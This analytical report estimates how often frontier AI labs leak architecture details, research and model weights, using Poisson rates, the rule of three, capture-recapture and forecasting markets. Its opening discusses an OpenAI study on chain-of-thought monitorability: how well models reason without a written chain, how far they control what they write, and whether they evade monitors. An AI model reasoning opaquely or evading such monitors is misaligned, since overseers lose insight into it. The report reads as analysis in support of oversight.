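On 10 November 2026, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by Pachocki and 14 co-authors, including Korbak. The paper examines two measurable stand-ins for monitorability: how well a model reasons without a written chain of thought, and how far it can control what it writes in one. Models reasoned better without a written chain when their base model had lower perplexity, meaning that it predicted text more accurately. "Some architectural changes" had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models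 could increase a model's control over the chain.

Both earlier explanations therefore have some support. More capable base models need to write less, as Raschka and Korbak thought, and architecture can matter too, contrary to the Chinese summary of Raschka's view. Pachocki and his co-authors called both measures imperfect. Inc. Russia also reports that in separate tests, models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at getting past a monitor.

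The study's summary doesn't specify which architectural changes were involved. Inc. Russia reports that the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that architecture had contributed to the loss of transparency. If that's accurate, OpenAI has come close to saying that at least one of its recent models has a design that makes it harder to monitor. But such a general finding doesn't show that the change was recurrent depth, or that Astra is the model that has it.

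| Statement | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Astra uses recurrent depth | One anonymous source, and a reply that doesn't deny it | Probable but unconfirmed |
| Astra's computation is at most twice as deep as GPT-4's | Pachocki's post | OpenAI's word; outsiders can't check it |
| Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models | System card | Confirmed |
| Some architectural changes help models reason without writing | November study | Confirmed in general |
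| Recurrent depth made Astra harder to monitor | Fits the study and the outside test | Open |
| OpenAI knowingly gave up readability for capability | Press reports | Unconfirmed |

OpenAI may already have filed a better document with the European Commission's AI Office. Pachocki and others had asked developers to report monitorability voluntarily, and TNW points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns this reporting into a filing with the AI Office. A filing that explained why Astra is harder to monitor could settle the question if the AI Office or OpenAI published it.

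## Turning the record into a rate

People who ask how often frontier AI developers leak may need different numbers. An investor estimating the chance that one company will have a leak next year needs the number of leak events per lab-year (one developer observed for one year). A security manager deciding how many people should know a secret would do better with the number of known leakers per 1,000 employee-years. Someone judging a rumour about a new model needs the share of earlier flagship models for which the same detail came out within a year of release.

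Nearly all the known cases fall between 1 January 2023 and late November 2026, a period of about 3.9 years. Over that period, the five labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) total 19.5 lab-years, a slight overcount because xAI has existed only since 2023.

A single rate for all secrets would also hide that companies guard some secrets better than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its weights at the fourth of RAND's five security levels but its methods only at the second, because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

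### Events per lab-year

The simplest case to start with is the architecture of OpenAI's models. Details of it reached the public for two models, GPT-4 and Astra. If each model counts as one event, the rate is

2 / 3.9 ≈ 0.51 a year.

Two events are very few, so the true rate could be quite different. The usual way to work out how different is the Poisson model, which assumes that events happen independently of each other and at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ a year, the chance of exactly k events in t years is

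P(k) = e^(−λt) × (λt)^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × ... × 1. For no events in one year, the formula reduces to e^(−λ). With λ at 0.51 that is about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance of at least one event in the next year.

The 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.06 to 1.85 events a year. Rates outside that range would make the actual count surprising. At 0.06 a year, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing two or more events in 3.9 years, and at 1.85 there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing two or fewer. The chance of at least one event next year is 6% at the bottom of the interval and 84% at the top.

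The leak rate across all five developers and all types of technical secret depends heavily on which cases count. Only three leaks are confirmed: the Q* story, Linwei Ding's theft from Google and the release of Meta's LLaMA weights. The reports on GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Astra are three more probable leaks. Doubtful cases include xAI's allegations against two engineers, the unauthorised use of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and the test results for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI may have released itself. It is also doubtful whether the four accounts of GPT-4's size or design published in 2023 came from four separate leaks.

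| Type of secret | Confirmed and probable leaks | Rate per lab-year (95% interval) | With doubtful cases | Rate per lab-year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, size and training figures | 3 | 0.15 (0.03 to 0.45) | 6 | 0.31 (0.11 to 0.67) |
| Unpublished research and test results | 1 | 0.05 (0.001 to 0.29) | 2 | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.37) |
| Code and internal technical files | 1 | 0.05 (0.001 to 0.29) | 3 | 0.15 (0.03 to 0.45) |
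| Model weights | 1 | 0.05 (0.001 to 0.29) | 1 | 0.05 (0.001 to 0.29) |
| Use of a restricted model | 0 | None known | 1 | 0.05 (0.001 to 0.29) |
| All types | 6 | 0.31 (0.11 to 0.67) | 13 | 0.67 (0.36 to 1.14) |

An average developer has a 14% chance of at least one technical leak in a year, based on the three confirmed cases alone. The estimate rises to 26% with the probable cases included and 49% with the doubtful ones as well. The confirmed count for architecture leaks is zero because OpenAI has never confirmed a figure for GPT-4, and that count is certainly too low. The full count of 13 is probably too high, since the accounts of GPT-4 may share a source.

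Whether Ding's case counts also depends on which date is used. He made his first uploads in May 2022 and his last in spring 2023, so dating each theft from its beginning would leave him out and reduce the confirmed total to two.

The table excludes accidental exposures. Adding the four known ones, three at Anthropic and one at Scale AI, to the six confirmed and probable leaks would raise the rate from 0.31 to 0.51 per lab-year.

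The average rate may not fit any particular developer. OpenAI accounts for three of the six confirmed and probable leaks, which gives it a rate of 0.77 a year and a 54% chance of at least one leak in the next year. Anthropic accounts for none. This difference could be chance, since all three leaks would fall on OpenAI one time in eight even if the two companies leaked equally often. Reporters may also have tried harder to find out about OpenAI, whose products were better known.

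### Why leaks cluster

The Poisson interval relies on leaks being spread at random over the period, but these were clustered. Five of the six confirmed and probable leaks date from 2023 and one from 2026, with none in 2024 or 2025. Random timing would put five or more of the six in the same calendar year only about 2% of the time.

Leaks can cluster for ordinary reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the design, which many people wanted to understand. Reporters and analysts all looked for the same details, and each published figure gave the next person something to ask sources about. Trouble inside a company can also make people talk, as in the week when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and the Q* story appeared. Accusations of taking files can cluster too. The two engineers whom xAI accuses left in the same summer, when a rival was hiring from its staff, and a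 company that finds one suspicious download will check the records of other recent leavers.

Events that cause or accompany one another carry less information than the same number of independent events. Under the Poisson model, the variance of the yearly counts (how widely they scatter around their average) should be about equal to the average. The counts of 5, 0, 0 and 1 have an average of 1.5 and a variance of 5.7, nearly four times as large. The width of the interval grows with the square root of that ratio, so an interval for the overall rate that accounts for this extra scatter would be about twice as wide as the one in the table, running from almost zero to about 1.0 per lab-year. This correction is rough because four yearly counts are too few to measure the ratio well.

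Because the leaks cluster, the rate also depends on the starting date. From January 2024 onwards there is one probable leak, the Astra report, in 14.5 lab-years. That is 0.07 leaks per lab-year, or a 7% chance for an average developer in the next year, compared with 26% using data from the whole period. The lower figure is better if 2023 was a one-off scramble for the first secret flagship model. But the doubtful cases include two from 2025 and two from 2026, so it would be rash to assume the problem went away. A figure between the two is reasonable, and a forecaster who expects another upheaval at one of the companies should choose a higher one.

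### No known theft of closed weights

Estimating how often OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lose the weights of their closed flagship models requires a different calculation, because nobody has documented a case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025, and none has become known since.

Dividing zero events by any number of lab-years gives a rate of zero, which is plainly too confident. The rule of three gives an upper limit instead. If the true rate is λ, the chance of seeing no event in T lab-years is e^(−λT). That chance falls to 5% when λT is almost exactly 3, so the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with an empty record is

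λ ≈ 3 / T.

Three developers observed for 3.9 years give 11.7 lab-years, and 3 / 11.7 is about 0.26 known losses per lab-year. At that rate, each company would have a 23% chance of a known loss in the next year, and there would be a 54% chance that at least one of the three would have one. These figures are upper limits and should not be used as estimates. A more sensible middle value is 0.06 per lab-year, the rate at which there would have been a 50% chance of no known losses over the period. It implies a 16% chance that at least one of the three will have a known loss next year.

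The rule of three is valid only when the count is zero. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) mentions at least one leading model, and arguably a second, that had already leaked and could not be recovered. The description fits LLaMA and Mistral's "miqu", but the count stays at zero because neither Meta nor Mistral is in the group. If Meta is added, there is one event in 15.6 lab-years, so the rule no longer applies and the rate is 0.06 per lab-year, with an interval of 0.002 to 0.36.

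Leaving Meta out is defensible because it distributed LLaMA to researchers, while the other three companies kept their flagship weights on their own or their partners' servers. The leak alone would not justify leaving it out, since excluding every company that had a leak would always bring the count to zero.

### Known leakers per 1,000 employee-years

A company with 5,000 employees has more people who could leak than one with 500. A rate per employee-year adjusts for this and a rate per lab-year doesn't, but developers publish few headcounts. Press reports put OpenAI's staff at about 770 in November 2023. Fortune (2026), citing a Financial Times report based on two unnamed sources, gives about 4,500 in March 2026 and a plan to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. Joining these points with straight lines gives around 10,000 employee-years from January 2023 to November 2026. The true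 figure could easily be 2,000 higher or lower.

No OpenAI employee has been publicly proven to have leaked a technical secret in that time. Somebody presumably disclosed GPT-4's design, the Q* project and Astra's architecture, but nobody outside the company knows who. By the rule of three, zero cases in 10,000 employee-years is compatible with a rate of up to 0.3 proven leakers per 1,000 employee-years.

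OpenAI dismissed five people over alleged leaking or mishandling of information, a rate of 0.5 per 1,000 employee-years, with a Poisson interval of 0.16 to 1.2. But it dismissed them in two groups, so there are only two events, and it has published no evidence that any of the five disclosed a technical secret.

There is only a rough figure for headcount across the whole industry. Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, wrote in a post quoted by Zvi that 1,386 people had signed "Pacing the Frontier", the petition for slower AI development. She guessed that they were 8 to 10% of all frontier lab employees, which implies a total of about 14,000 to 17,000.

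OpenAI's numbers provide a check on her guess. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 of the signatories worked there. That is 8.8% of a staff of 4,500, in the middle of Wang's range, but only 6.6% if OpenAI had already grown to 6,000 by the time of the petition. If staff elsewhere also signed at 6.6%, the industry would have about 21,000 employees. With either percentage, the total is in the low tens of thousands.

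If the workforce averaged half of Wang's figure over the period, the industry had roughly 30,000 employee-years. Ding is the only person in the industry whom a court has found responsible for taking technical secrets, which gives a rate of 0.03 per 1,000 employee-years. Adding the two engineers whom xAI accuses and the five people OpenAI dismissed raises the rate to about 0.27.

Ding may not belong in this workforce, since he worked on Google's data centres and not on its models. His lawyers claimed that 160,000 people could open many of the documents. One thief among that many people over 3.9 years gives a rate of 0.0016 per 1,000 people per year, about a twentieth of the industry figure. The best denominator would be the number of people with access to the stolen secret, but no developer publishes it.

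*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, tried to estimate that number. It estimated that about 1,000 people had broad access to a leading American developer's methods, rising to 2,000 in 2026. It assumed that 0.5% of them were passing secrets to China, as spies or under coercion, and that the share would peak in 2026 at 1%, or about 20 people at one company.

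Dean's figure is the share of staff leaking at one moment, whereas a rate per employee-year counts new cases over time, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, his figure of 10 active leakers per 1,000 staff is far above anything in the public record. He based his starting value on a comparison with spies in the Manhattan Project, not on observation of AI companies. Any such spies at AI companies would mostly stay hidden, so the lack of known cases does not refute him.

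### Details that came out within a year

Counting by model avoids having to decide whether several reports are one leak or many, because the only question for each model is whether a detail became public within a year of its release. GPT-4 is a natural starting point because, as The Decoder notes, it was the first model whose parameter count OpenAI withheld.

In the table, a detail is official if the developer gave it, leaked if it appears to have come from inside the company, and estimated if outsiders worked it out from public evidence. Architecture means only the basic type, such as a mixture of experts, and training data means at least the size of the dataset. Vague phrases such as "public and licensed data" don't count as official details. Compute is measured in arithmetic operations.

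| Model and release | Parameter count | Architecture | Training data | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Leaked: 1.8 trillion | Leaked: mixture of experts | Leaked: 13 trillion tokens | Leaked, by calculation: 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| PaLM 2, May 2023 | Leaked: 340 billion | Unknown | Leaked: 3.6 trillion tokens | Leaked, by calculation: 7 × 10²⁴ |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, early 2024 | Unknown | Official: mixture of experts | Unknown | Estimated: 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
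| Claude 3 Opus, early 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Estimated: 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Estimated: 200 billion | Unknown | Unknown | Estimated: 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Estimated: 400 billion | Unknown | Unknown | Estimated: 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Estimated: 6.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Estimated: 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
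| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Estimated: 1.5 to 9.7 trillion | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Unknown | Leaked: recurrent depth | Unknown | Unknown |

Eight of these models have been out for at least a year. The parameter count leaked within a year of release for two of them, or 25%, with a 95% interval of 3 to 65%. Information about training data and compute leaked for the same two models, so those rates are also 25%. Google published Gemini 1.5 Pro's basic architecture itself, so that model is excluded from the architecture rate. Among the other seven, the architecture leaked for one, or 14%.

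Astra's architecture leaked before the model's release, but neither Astra nor GPT-5.5 has been out for a full year. Adding Astra alone because it leaked would bias the share upwards. With both included, the architecture leaked for two of nine models, or 22%, and that share could still rise. The *GPT-6 Astra* entry in APXML, a third-party catalogue, still lists the model's parameters and architecture as undisclosed.

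Almost all of this comes from 2023. No parameter count is known to have leaked for the table's six models from 2024 and 2025, which is compatible with a true share of up to 39%. GPT-5 isn't in the table, but none of the four details is known to have leaked for it either, so including it would lower the shares a little. The starting estimate for a supposedly leaked parameter count of a current model should therefore be well below the 25% for the whole period.

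#### How far to trust the estimates

Most of the compute figures come from Epoch AI, which labels each by reliability. Its own estimate for GPT-4, based on hardware and training time, is 2.1 × 10²⁵, about a quarter higher than the figure calculated from parameters and tokens. For several closed models, Epoch instead estimated compute from scores on standard tests. It fitted curves relating compute to scores for models whose training compute is known, then read off the amount that would match the closed model's scores. When Epoch tried this on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It calls the figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative.

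Estimated sizes can be even less reliable, as happened with GPT-5.5. In April 2026 Bojie Li of the start-up Pine AI published a method for estimating a model's size from how many obscure facts it knows. Larger models can memorise more of them, so Li asked 89 models of known size 1,400 factual questions, fitted a line relating score to size, and used it to estimate the sizes of closed models. Thompson lists the result for GPT-5.5 as about 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion.

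Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code and found two serious problems. First, the code raised any negative score on a group of questions to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This inflated the scores of small models, which guess wrongly more often, and so made each further gain in score seem to require a much larger model. Second, about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, outside Li's original interval. Benjamin and Lawrence took the drop as evidence that the method was fragile and did not claim that 1.5 trillion was the true size.

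A few estimates might actually be leaked figures. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, pointed out the model sizes in *MEDEC*, the paper on medical notes with Microsoft co-authors. Besides GPT-4, it lists GPT-4o at 200 billion parameters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 175 billion and OpenAI's o1-preview at 300 billion. If the figures for GPT-4o and Sonnet came from insiders, the share of models with a leaked parameter count would rise from two of eight to four of eight.

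That is unlikely, and the list looks like a collection of public guesses. Microsoft would have had no obvious way to know the size of Anthropic's model, and Epoch AI estimated the same month that it had about 400 billion parameters. The paper also lists GPT-3.5 Turbo at 175 billion parameters, which is GPT-3's published size and far more than GPT-3.5 Turbo's measured width suggests if it is an ordinary dense model.

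### Published forecasts

Forecasting sites have mostly asked about model weights. Questions about other technical details are hard to settle because someone has to confirm the answer. In early 2023, the prediction market Polymarket opened a question about GPT-4's parameter count. As Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023) noted, OpenAI released the model about a month later without giving the number.

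The most specific forecast comes from Manifold, a market where people bet play money. Its question on whether a major developer will report stolen model weights before 2027 stood at 41% in May 2026. The question resolves yes only if Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses a cyberattack and says it believes someone stole proprietary weights. No such case was known among the four companies from January 2023 to May 2026, a total of 13.6 lab-years. Even the highest rate consistent with that record under the rule of three gives only about a 40% chance of a case in the remaining seven months. The rate at which a record with no cases would have been 50% likely gives an 11% chance.

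The market price of 41% therefore made sense only if attacks were becoming much more successful, or if companies would announce a theft they could have kept secret. One automated trader estimated 18% and bet against the market, arguing that Anthropic's disclosure about Mythos Preview was the closest case and that Anthropic had said no weights were stolen.

Metaculus, a site that combines forecasts without betting, has a broader question that covers both leaks and theft of any frontier developer's weights before 2030. In December 2024, six people put the chance at 57%. By August 2025, Metaculus showed 68%. If the risk is spread evenly over the remaining time, those forecasts imply 0.17 and 0.26 events a year across the industry. If LLaMA counts, the record shows almost the same rate, with one weight leak among five developers in 3.9 years, or 0.26 a year. Six forecasters are too few for this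 agreement to be strong evidence.

Astral Codex Ten describes a comparison in which Metaculus's forecasts were more accurate than Manifold's on 48 of the 64 questions that both platforms asked. But the comparison covered questions of every kind, not specifically rare events in a secretive industry.

Forecasters give much lower probabilities on narrower questions. In September 2026, 14 people on Metaculus gave a 7% chance that anyone would confirm before 2027 that the AI agents behind the Hugging Face attack had taken OpenAI weights. Two Manifold markets listed by Accrue's *Manifold Creator* show a 9% chance that GPT-4's weights had already leaked on the dark web and a 5% chance that proof would emerge before 2025 that China had them. Traders on Manifold's *Will AlphaFold 3 weights be leaked by 2025-01-31?* gave 11%. Google DeepMind was sharing that protein model with approved applicants,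 much as Meta had shared LLaMA.

An older question concerned OPT-175B, a language model whose weights Meta gave to researchers on request. On Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), 57 forecasters put the chance of a public leak or hack by the start of 2023 at 1%, and none happened. Two months after the deadline, the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had distributed in a similar way, were on 4chan. The outcome for OPT is only weak evidence for the 1% estimate, because a leak would have been unlikely even if the true chance had been 20%.

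## Estimating the leaks that nobody sees

A rate based on known cases misses disclosures that left no trace and includes some reported leaks that never happened. If K is the number of reported leaks, f the share of those reports that are false, and d the chance that a real leak becomes known, the actual number is roughly

N ≈ K × (1 − f) / d.

In a hypothetical year, the press reports 10 leaks to journalists. If 20% of the reports are false and 80% of real leaks to journalists get published, there were about 10 × 0.8 / 0.8 = 10 real leaks, because the two errors cancel out. In the same year, companies twice allege that an employee passed secrets to a rival. If one allegation is false and only 5% of such transfers come to light, there were about 2 × 0.5 / 0.05 = 20 transfers. If only 1% come to light, there were about 100. In either case, rivals received more leaks than journalists did, even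 though the public knew of fewer cases.

Nobody has measured d for AI developers, but it is probably low for private disclosures. Google had logs of Linwei Ding's uploads but looked for them only after a tip from a stranger. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay on the blog of the safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck writes that researchers at frontier developers occasionally tell him things, unprompted, that "seem like leaks of important proprietary information". He also often hears gossip about one company from friends at another. If only 20 outsiders each heard one such secret a year, that would make 20 leaks a year, compared with six confirmed or probable leaks in the public record since the start of 2023.

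False events are more common where many people want an answer, as they did about GPT-4's size. Guesses then circulate as inside information. The likely error therefore differs by route:

| Route | What a count misses | What inflates it | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporters and analysts | Conversations that never lead to an article | Rumours, guesses and repeated sources | Either direction |
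| Files taken or passed on | Copying that nobody noticed or that companies settled privately | Allegations that no court has tested | Too low |
| Methods carried in memory | Almost everything | Suspicion when a rival finds the same method | Much too low |
| Contractors and testers | Shared accounts, instructions and results | Intrusions that people mistake for leaks | Too low |
| Accidental exposure | Files found by people who stay quiet | Harmless files that people describe as secrets | Somewhat too low |

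Even public cases are easy to miss. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) mentions that in July 2025 a DOGE staff member accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models. With the three exposures at Anthropic and the one at Scale AI, that makes five known accidental exposures.

### Capture–recapture

Ecologists who can't count every fish in a lake use a method called capture–recapture. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If a third of the second batch has marks, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish in the lake.

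The same reasoning works with two lists of leaks. Suppose the press has revealed 10 leaks, court cases or company action have revealed 6, and 2 are on both lists. The press found 2 of the 6 leaks on the other list, which suggests that it finds about a third of all leaks. Its 10 would then be a third of the total:

N ≈ 10 × 6 / 2 = 30.

The lists contain 14 different leaks between them, so about 16 would be unknown. With numbers this small, one case makes a large difference. The estimated total would be 60 if only one leak were on both lists and 20 if three were. A standard adjustment for small samples gives a total of about 25 for the original figures.

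The method requires the two lists to be independent, meaning that a leak's appearance on one doesn't change its chance of appearing on the other. Lists of leaks from AI developers don't meet this requirement. A press report can prompt a company to investigate, as happened after the article on Astra's architecture. If press reports led companies to identify two more of the leaks already on the press list, the company list would have 8 leaks and 4 would be on both lists. The estimate would fall to 10 × 8 / 4 = 20, although the number of leaks had not changed.

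Lawsuits also attract reporters. If newspapers covered all six court and company cases, the press list would grow to 14 and include every case on the other list. The formula would then give a total of 14 × 6 / 6 = 14, which implies no hidden leaks. Counting only leaks that the press found first would avoid this, but it would make the estimate too high. Reporters mainly hear from people who want publicity, while companies mainly sue people who copied files for a rival, so the lists would overlap less than they would by chance.

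The worst problem is that some leaks could never appear on either list. If 100 engineers described secret methods to friends at rival companies and nobody found out, the lists would still contain 10 and 6 leaks, with 2 on both, and the estimate would still be 30.

The actual record doesn't support a calculation either. Of the six confirmed and probable leaks, four came out through the press, one (Ding's) through a court, and one (LLaMA) on a message board. No leak is clearly on both lists, so the formula divides by zero. If OpenAI's dismissals after the Astra report put that case on the company list, that single change moves the estimate from undefined to 4 × 2 / 1 = 8, but OpenAI has not said that it found the source.

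### What engineers tell rivals in other industries

Surveys can find disclosures that never reach a newspaper or court. Schrader (1990), in *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms*, surveyed 294 technical managers and engineers in the American steel industry. In the previous year, 85% had received at least one request for specific technical information from a colleague at another steel firm, and 19% had received ten or more. Only 2% of those asked had never helped. Of all respondents, 83% had given information to another firm.

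That is 830 people per 1,000 in a year. Courts have found about 0.03 people per 1,000 a year responsible for taking technical secrets from a frontier AI developer. The two figures measure different things, because Schrader counted any technical help, with or without the employer's approval. But the gap shows that someone counting lawsuits might see little of the flow between companies.

In one exchange that Schrader describes, a steel mill had trouble starting a new casting machine, so its superintendent called an acquaintance at a direct competitor that used the same equipment. The acquaintance helped, and the superintendent then owed him a favour. Schrader's interviews also suggested that recipients customarily did not pass such information on to a third firm, which would help keep it out of public view. Von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, explains that engineers turn to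 competitors because much of the specialised knowledge they need is unpublished, and people doing the same work are the most likely to have it.

Schrader argues that most of this was trading in the employers' interest. Steel firms competed mainly on quality, price and service, and prices did not closely follow production costs. A firm could therefore tell a rival how to make its bearings last longer without losing customers, but advice on improving the quality of the steel would have done more damage. In AI, a cheaper training method also lets a company train a better model with the same chips, so it is hard to help a rival cut costs without helping it compete. AI engineers may therefore share less than steel engineers did, but nobody has run a similar survey to find out.

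In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, the economist Edwin Mansfield measured how quickly such information leaked, but not how often. On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Detailed information about how a new product or process worked generally reached them within about a year.

GPT-4 fits that pattern, since SemiAnalysis published its detailed account about 11 months after OpenAI finished training the model. Later models seem not to fit, because no parameter count is known to have leaked for the main models of 2024 and 2025. But Mansfield measured when rivals knew, and competitors may have learned figures that never became public. A developer could therefore keep a secret out of the press for years and still have only a year's advantage.

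Mansfield's figures are also old. In *Changing Appropriability Conditions and Technological Opportunities of Innovation in Japan*, Nagata, Goto and Ohnishi compared surveys of Japanese companies from 1994 and 2020. By 2020, rivals took considerably longer to imitate an innovation, and companies relied less on competitors as a source of technical opportunities. Imitation takes longer than learning a secret, because the rival also has to build the product. The researchers suggest that competition over innovation in Japan had weakened, which would not describe the AI industry well.

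### Grimes's model of large conspiracies

Another approach is to start with a secret that did come out and estimate how likely each person was to reveal it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, did this to test whether thousands of people could have hidden a faked moon landing or a cure for cancer. His formula for the chance of exposure within t years is

L = 1 − e^(−tφ), with φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N,

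where N is the number of people who know the secret and p is the chance that any one of them exposes it in a year, deliberately or by accident. He worked backwards to p from three exposed scandals, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each came out.

| Scandal | People involved, at most | Years until exposure | p per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
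| US National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment for syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes deliberately chose high values for N. The figure of 30,000 is the security agency's whole staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the programme. A larger N makes each person look more discreet, so his lowest value of p is meant to be the most favourable one for secrecy. With that value and 15,000 people, φ is about 0.06, which gives about a 6% chance of exposure in one year.

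Three days after publication, a reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that the formula was wrong when the number of conspirators changed. Grimes had used the exposure rate at the end of the period as if it had applied throughout. As conspirators died, the calculated chance that the secret had already come out could therefore fall, which is impossible. Grimes (2016) fixed the problem in *Correction* by adding up the rate over time. The error doesn't affect the 6% calculation, which assumes a constant number of people.

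Even after the correction, the model treats φ as the average number of exposures a year, but the formula for φ calculates the chance of at least one, which can't exceed 1. This caps the chance of exposure within a year at 63%, however many people know. The difference hardly matters for 15,000 people at the lowest leak rate. But for the 411,000 people NASA employed in 1965, it roughly doubles the time until exposure is 95% likely. Grimes got 3.7 years, while multiplying the number of people by p gives about 1.8.

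Critics objected more strongly to the data. In the discussion under nmrqip's comment, Martin Robbins wrote that three cases could not support a general value of p, especially when one result was more than 50 times the other two. The economist Richard Tol agreed that three cases were too few. The paper's handling editor, Chris Bauch, answered that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used the corrected formula but kept the old leak rate.

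Six confirmed and probable AI leaks over roughly 30,000 employee-years come to about 200 leaks per million employees per year, which is nearly 50 times Grimes's lowest value and close to his highest. The comparison is rough, because whoever posted LLaMA's weights may not have worked for a developer.

Several differences explain the gap. Grimes modeled a single secret, but a frontier developer has many, and a leak of any one of them adds to the count. He also counted only disclosures serious enough to end a conspiracy, whereas an AI leak may be a single number that an employee can mention without much thought. His inflated values for N lower p further, while the AI estimate uses only the developers' staff.

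Grimes also acknowledged that his estimates of p might be too high, because he could study only exposed conspiracies. Correcting for this bias would widen the gap. The 6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often AI developers leak, though it may be a reasonable lower limit for a single secret that 15,000 people know. It doesn't cover quiet disclosures to a rival, which don't make the secret public.

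### Knowledge that spreads without leaks

Competitors often catch up without receiving any secrets, so similar products are weak evidence of hidden leaks. Hiring is the hardest case to classify because outsiders can rarely tell whether a new employee brought only general skills or also a former employer's secret methods.

*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure how long ideas take to move through the American economy. Despite its title, it studies published work rather than unauthorised disclosure. Between firms, the most common delay was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These delays are longer than Mansfield's, but they include the time it takes someone to use an idea and publish the result.

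Rivals can also discover the same thing independently. Schrader cites a survey of 650 research managers across 130 lines of business, most of whom said that other firms could duplicate a typical unpatented innovation within a reasonable time and for considerably less than the innovator had spent. A possible AI example is the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more training data. According to Buck, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew them before Google DeepMind published them. The three companies may have found them separately, or gossip may have helped.

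Finally, besides studying a released model, competitors can train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation.

Shared arbitrary details are better evidence of a leak than shared ideas. Two teams may both decide to use a mixture of experts because it saves money. They are much less likely to choose the same internal names for their files or make the same unusual mistake in their code.

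### Do developers have many important secrets?

Buck argues that AI companies have little "secret sauce". He guesses that a job at a frontier developer would be worth about as much to him as knowing now what he would otherwise learn over the next 2.5 months, and company employees he asked gave a similar median estimate. A job gives access to only one company's secrets, and some projects there are closed to most staff.

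His main evidence is that models with downloadable weights are not far behind the best closed ones, although their developers have less computing power and worse data. If closed developers had many powerful secret methods, the gap should be larger. But he also notes that developers of open models probably rely heavily on distillation, so their products may be closer to the frontier than their methods are.

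The estimate of 2.5 months is also narrower than a competitor's would be, because Buck is asking only what would help him make AI safer. He already hears more than most outsiders do, and he considers the details of a model's architecture mostly unimportant for that purpose. A competitor might pay a great deal for a method that cut its training costs by a fifth, even if a safety researcher could learn nothing from it.

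Delaney and Acharya argue for taking the secrets more seriously because the most valuable one is often the unreleased model itself, which stays inside the company for months before customers can use it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it also had a model that had reached gold-medal level at the world's leading mathematics competition and that it did not plan to release for months. A thief who took a model soon after training would gain those months of advantage as well as the weights.

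They expect companies to keep more models to themselves as AI becomes useful for AI research, since selling such a model would also help competitors. Buck thinks competition is currently pushing companies to release models faster, but he agrees that a company with a clear lead could become much more secretive. The two essays differ more on how much insiders know now than on what will happen in the future.

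If Buck is right, there could be many hidden leaks that make little difference, because rivals already know the leaked information or will soon learn it. A high estimate of unseen leaks would then not mean large losses. If Delaney and Acharya are right, a single hidden transfer could matter more than all the known press leaks combined.

### Secrets that held for months

Buck says that GPT-4 was released about seven months after its main training, and that it would have been useful to know during that time how much more capable it was than people might have expected. He gives a similar period of ten months for o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, released in September 2024. But he counts from November 2023, when the press reported on Q*, so only the method and the full results stayed secret for those ten months.

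A secret can last for months even if the leak rate is fairly high. Suppose 500 people know about an unreleased model, and each has the highest annual chance of exposing it in Grimes's table, 245 in a million. The chance of exposure is about 7% over seven months and about 9% over ten. Keeping a secret for that long doesn't show that a company is unusually good at secrecy.

Outsiders usually learn that a developer kept a secret only after the developer releases the model or describes the method. They cannot count the secrets that developers are still keeping or the leaks that nobody detected, so they cannot calculate what share of secrets stay secret.

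Public silence also doesn't prove that rivals were ignorant, as with the Chinchilla scaling laws. A company can also wrongly assume that its rivals already know its secrets. Buck has heard that OpenAI made this mistake while keeping quiet about its use of reinforcement learning to train models to reason in writing.

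## What raises and lowers the leak rate

To estimate the risk for one developer, one secret and one period, a forecaster can start from the average for that class of secret and multiply it by a factor for each way in which the case is unusual:

expected leaks = base rate × factor 1 × factor 2 × ... × years.

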